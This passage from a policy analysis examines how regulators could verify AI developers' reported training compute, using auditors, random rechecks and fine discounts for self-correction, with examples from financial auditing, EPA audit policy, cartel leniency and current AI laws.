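Goyal and colleagues explain that developers resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data, and because even being able to query a model can help someone copy it. They describe a range of arrangements, from a few evaluators embedded in a company with deep access to a larger group of outside auditors with more independence but less access. To check a compute figure, an auditor mostly needs chip records, job logs and bills rather than the model's weights. Those records can still reveal how efficiently a company trains, so a developer should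 be able to reject an auditor that also advises a rival, but not to keep rejecting auditors until it gets the one it wants.

Developers can also argue that auditors have reputations to protect. An auditor whose approval nobody trusts has little to sell, and an honest developer may pay more for a strict auditor to prove that its figures are true. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from Gujarat that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices. But if developers can choose their auditors, dishonest ones may hire lenient firms, so auditors' concern for their reputations would help the authority least when a figure is false.

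### What financial auditors did with their reputations

Financial auditing is a good test of the argument that auditors will be careful in order to protect their reputations, because a few large, well-known firms audit most big companies. Arthur Andersen had as much reputation to lose as almost any auditor. Its collapse after the Enron fraud shows that the penalty for a bad audit can be severe, but the risk of that penalty didn't prevent the failure.

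Andersen does not seem to have been an exception. In the study by Dyck and colleagues described earlier, Andersen's clients appeared no more dishonest than other companies, and only about a third of corporate frauds normally came to light, even though other large auditors with intact reputations were checking the books.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict of interest when the borrower pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. A rating is a forecast, so the difference doesn't prove false reporting, but we would expect it if fees influenced judgement.

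After the accounting scandals, the United States created an oversight body in 2002 that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed, and companies kept choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even when a few large firms do the auditing, reporting doesn't stay reliable without regulatory oversight. Reputation probably helps alongside repeat checks, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it instead.

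### Rechecking only a few audits

Gujarat's 20% recheck rate would be less effective for AI developers if the authority applied it to whole audits. In the first year of Gujarat's new system, 18 firms audited 163 plants, about nine each. If engineers recheck a fifth of plants, a firm with nine plants has an 87% chance of having at least one rechecked. An AI auditor with one client has only a 20% chance each year. To deter the three-client firm in the earlier example, the chance of being caught must be 33% for each false figure it approves.

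The authority could instead recheck a fifth of the records in every audit. In the earlier example, ten of the 200 days that a developer reported as research were really training. Suppose the auditor approved all ten. A second team that draws 40 of the 200 days at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If the team recognises only half of the false days it picks, the chance of exposing the auditor's mistake is still about 65%.

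Engineers can usually recheck a plant's emissions two weeks after an audit by measuring them again, but a training run is over, so a second team of auditors depends on the same records as the first. The second team should therefore get the bills directly from the cloud company, where there is one. Two competent auditors can also disagree about whether a run counts as research, so the authority should punish auditors for ignoring or concealing evidence rather than for every difference of opinion.

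The people who recheck audits may eventually become too friendly with the auditors as well. Duflo and colleagues warn that this could weaken their results over periods longer than two years. An authority could guard against this by regularly replacing the recheckers and having its own staff repeat a few of their checks.

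## Should a developer that corrects its own figure pay less?

A developer's own staff are often the first to find a wrong compute figure. An engineer reviewing old logs may notice that nobody counted the discarded synthetic data, or a new chief executive may learn what the last one hid. If the developer would owe the full fine whether it confesses or gets caught, it is better off keeping quiet, because it might never get caught.

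### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large a discount would change this. A company that has broken a rule can pay a smaller sanction r for certain, or stay silent and face a chance p of the full sanction F. If it cares only about average losses, it confesses when

r ≤ p × F

If the fine is €50 million and the chance of punishment is 20%, staying silent costs the developer €10 million on average. It would therefore rather correct its figure and pay €9.9 million, a discount of about 80%. In general, the discount has to be at least 1 − p, where p is the chance of punishment, so an authority that punishes only 5% of false reports has to offer at least 95%.

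Such a discount hardly weakens deterrence, because a developer considering a false report still expects to lose about €10 million whether it confesses or risks the fine.

The authority saves money because it doesn't have to audit developers that confess. Suppose 25 of 100 developers have filed false figures and the authority audits one in five, at €1 million per audit. If all 25 confess, it needs 15 audits instead of 20. It has to keep auditing one in five of the other 75, because the risk of an audit makes confessing worthwhile. It also has to collect payments from liars it wouldn't have caught. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the authority still saves money overall in this example as long as handling each payment costs less than €250,000.

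Confessing also removes a risk. The cautious developer in the earlier examples was worth €100 million before it gained €10 million by lying. It would pay up to about €12.6 million to escape a 20% chance of a €50 million fine.

A developer might confess to less than it did. Suppose the price is €10 million for understating compute by a factor of 3 and €4 million for a factor of 1.2. Kaplow and Shavell's answer is to keep auditing developers that make small confessions, but less often than those that confess nothing:

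audit rate = (highest price − price paid) / (F − price paid)

The authority would audit 20% of developers that confess nothing, 13% of those that pay €4 million and none of those that pay €10 million. A developer that understated threefold but admits only a smaller error pays €4 million and has a 13% chance of paying another €46 million. Its expected payment is about €10 million, the same as if it had admitted the full error, so it saves nothing by hiding the rest.

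If every liar confesses, any developer that an audit still flags will be an honest one flagged by mistake. Real schemes won't persuade every liar to confess, but the more that do, the more carefully the authority should examine the remaining cases.

### Revisions that should cost nothing

Some developers that correct their figures have done nothing wrong. One is the developer in the earlier example that planned for 33% utilisation and then saw 40% in its logs, provided it notifies the Commission in time. Penalising it for that revision would give its engineers a reason not to check the logs.

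A developer that lied will try to pass off its confession as a revision. The authority can tell them apart by comparing when the developer learned the true total with when it reported it. If the developer learned of the higher utilisation from its logs on day 10 but corrects its figure on day 200, it is confessing. Sealing a digital fingerprint of the logs, as suggested earlier for audits, would stop the developer from changing the first date.

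The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used similar rules since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, it reduces or waives fines for companies that report their own violations. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, list the main conditions:

- The company finds the violation through its own audit or compliance system, not through monitoring that the law already requires.
- It reports within 21 days of discovery, and before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
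- It usually fixes the problem within 60 days.
- The violation doesn't repeat a recent one and hasn't caused serious harm.

A compute authority could copy most of this, but it would have to define "discovery". An engineer may suspect an error in March, a lawyer may agree in June that the missing runs should have been counted, and the board may accept the new total in September. If the 21 days started only when the board accepted the total, the company could push back its deadline by postponing the board meeting.

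Careless mistakes fall between revisions and lies. If the fine for carelessness is €10 million and a developer that stays silent has a 10% chance of being punished, it should pay at most €1 million for correcting the figure. Even that may discourage internal checks, a problem that Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) discuss for pollution audits in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. Waiving the fine for careless errors would avoid this problem but remove part of the reason to count carefully.

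### Waiting until an audit looms

A discount can encourage lying if the developer can claim it too late. Suppose a developer can correct its figure and pay €9.9 million at any time, even after the authority has told it to expect an audit. It could then file a false figure, gain €10 million, and confess only if it is told an audit is coming. With a one-in-five chance of an audit, it would pay about €2 million on average and keep about €8 million.

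A penalty for confessing that is too low from the start does similar damage. If confessing costs €4 million, the developer can lie, confess the next day and keep €6 million without risk.

The fine for a developer that corrects its own figure therefore has to rise as the authority gets closer to detecting the false report. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one when they already have a lot. In the next table, the full fine is again €50 million and the other numbers are invented.

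| When the developer confesses | Share of liars that get this far | Chance of punishment from then on | Highest price it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100% | 20% | €10 million |
| After a request for its chip records | 40% | 50% | €25 million |
| After an auditor finds undeclared training | 22% | 90% | €45 million |

A developer that lies and plans to confess at the second stage has a 40% chance of paying €25 million, which again makes its expected penalty €10 million. Planning to confess at the third stage gives the same expected penalty, so the developer gains nothing by waiting.

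The authority also has to decide what counts as a check, because a check ends the offer of the lowest penalty. When the AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026, the letters probably did little to raise any one company's risk of being caught misreporting compute. If every letter like that ended the offer, it would rarely be open. A request for a particular developer's chip records is a better cutoff. With random audits, the cutoff should be the moment a developer is drawn, so that it can't confess for the lowest penalty between the draw and the auditor's visit.

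### Late safety work and lost customers

The only cost of confessing considered so far is the money the developer pays the authority, but a developer that confesses must also start the safety duties it avoided. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that polluters that stay silent clean up only when an authority catches them. Similarly, if a hidden AI model has a 20% chance of being caught, it gets its missing evaluations one time in five, whereas the authority can require them every time a developer confesses.

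This benefit is a reason to encourage confessions, but a developer deciding whether to confess will also consider the cost of the missing work. Suppose that work costs €2 million. A silent developer has a 20% chance of paying €52 million, or €10.4 million on average. A developer that confesses is certain to pay for the work, so it will accept a fine of at most €8.4 million. The discount is most useful soon after release, because evaluating a model that the developer has already withdrawn protects almost nobody.

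Losing customers has the same effect. If exposure costs the developer an amount L in lost profit, the highest fine it will accept for confessing is

p × F − (1 − p) × L

In the example without safety work, a €5 million loss from exposure lowers that fine from €10 million to €6 million. If the loss exceeds €12.5 million, the developer will stay silent even when confessing carries no fine. The authority could keep corrections confidential, but other developers would then learn less about how often false figures come to light.

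### What happened when cartel members confessed

The best-known discounts for confession are in cartel law. In the EU, the first company to expose a secret cartel can escape its fine entirely, and companies that come forward later get smaller reductions. The United States made its own leniency policy more generous in 1993. Nathan Miller (2009) studied American cartel cases from 1985 to 2005 and found that discoveries rose around the time of that reform, then fell below their earlier level. This pattern is consistent with the policy first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, but discoveries could also have fallen because cartels learned to hide better.

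Leniency schemes for cartels work partly because members race to confess, since each knows that another could confess first and leave it to pay. They can also be worth offering after an investigation begins, because one member's confession helps convict the others. A developer that lies alone has no partners who could confess first, and its late confession helps convict only itself.

The developer could face a similar race against its own employees. The economists Angelucci and Han note that corporate leniency schemes often protect the employees involved too, but that separate schemes for employees are rare. Suppose 20 people know about a false figure. If a promise of leniency raised each person's chance of reporting it from 2% to 5%, the chance of at least one report would rise from 33% to 64%. The developer would then have a strong reason to confess first.

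### Did polluters that confessed clean up?

The EPA's policy is a closer parallel because a single company reports on itself. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after disclosing violations. Regulators also shifted their attention to other companies.

The 2008 version compares 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not, matching them by industry and by their recent inspections and violations. After disclosure, accidental and other one-time releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, and inspections fell by 17%. Facilities with clean records accounted for most of the improvement. Their releases fell by 23%, while those of facilities with recent violations fell by a statistically insignificant 7%.

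Companies chose whether to disclose, so managers who had already decided to clean up may have been more likely to confess. The facilities also reported their own releases, and a facility that expects fewer inspections could underreport. The study is therefore better evidence that honest companies use such a policy than that the policy changes how dishonest companies behave.

Researchers disagree about which companies are rewarded for disclosing. Toffel and Short found that disclosure was followed by fewer inspections only at facilities with clean records. Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, studied hazardous waste and found that facilities with poor records gained more from disclosing. She also found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, and warned that some might do so to avoid later enforcement.

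Most of the disclosed violations were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared them with violations that the EPA had found on its own, and doubted the agency's claims of success. Over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping rather than pollution, and some may have been disclosed to distract regulators from worse problems. A false compute figure is a reporting violation, so companies might be willing to disclose one. But a developer could correct a 2% error to look trustworthy while hiding a whole training run.

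An authority should keep checking developers that have corrected their own figures. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that Short found monitoring companies to be more effective than warning them at making them keep their promises to police themselves.

### What the law offers now

| Law or policy | Way to correct a figure | Stated benefit of coming forward |
|---|---|---|
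| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Send the Commission a late or corrected notice | None, though the Commission must consider certain commitments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Correct or renew the disclosure statement | The $1,000 daily penalty stops |
| California's SB 53 | No specific route for compute | None |
| US Justice Department policy, 2025 | Report the crime before an investigation threatens | Usually no charges, but the company gives up its profit |

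When the European Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it considers a provider's commitments, including those made under Article 93. Providers make Article 93 commitments during talks about a risk the Commission has already identified, so counting them rewards cooperation after a check has begun. Article 101 doesn't mention providers that report their own errors before anyone asks, whereas Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities, lists whether the company itself reported the infringement as a factor. The Commission could still treat an early correction as making an infringement shorter or less serious, but a developer can't calculate in advance how much this would reduce its fine.

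The New York State Legislature requires large frontier developers to renew their disclosure statement after any material change to the information in it. But the statement doesn't have to include training compute, so a new compute total usually doesn't change it. The National Law Review notes that developers may also amend their reports, but this applies to reports of safety incidents.

The Justice Department comes closest to publishing what a company will pay if it confesses. Under the May 2025 version of its Criminal Division's policy, prosecutors don't charge a company that reports its own crime in time, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still gives up what it gained, which in the running example would be €10 million. That is almost exactly the confession price, because the fine in that example is just large enough to deter.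 But much of the gain from a false compute figure is time, which prosecutors can't easily measure or take back. A company that starts cooperating only after an investigation has begun can get at most half off its fine.

This policy helps only if the false figure was a federal crime, for instance because it misled a federal agency or investors. It also doesn't protect the managers who chose the figure, and a lie to a federal agency is still a crime after it is corrected. Managers who risk prison may therefore block a confession that would benefit the company.

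### When silence is the better bet

A developer has the least reason to come forward if it never filed and later finds that it crossed a threshold. The smaller European developer from the earlier examples faces a maximum fine of €15 million, a 10% chance of punishment and compliance costs of €1 million. Even if it expected to pay the maximum fine and the compliance costs when caught, silence would cost it only €1.6 million on average. If it files late, it has to pay the €1 million for compliance, so it gains by filing only if the fine is below €600,000, or 4% of the maximum. Nothing in Article 101 guarantees such a reduction.

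A large American developer faces a similar choice. If it hid its first frontier model throughout 2027, the penalties in California, New York and Illinois could reach about $7.7 million. At a 10% chance of punishment, staying silent would cost it $770,000 on average, so it would need to expect a discount of at least 90% on the penalties before coming forward. An attorney general might well decide not to sue over an honest mistake that the developer reported itself, but none of the three state laws provides for this, and the developer's lawyer can't tell it what filing will cost.
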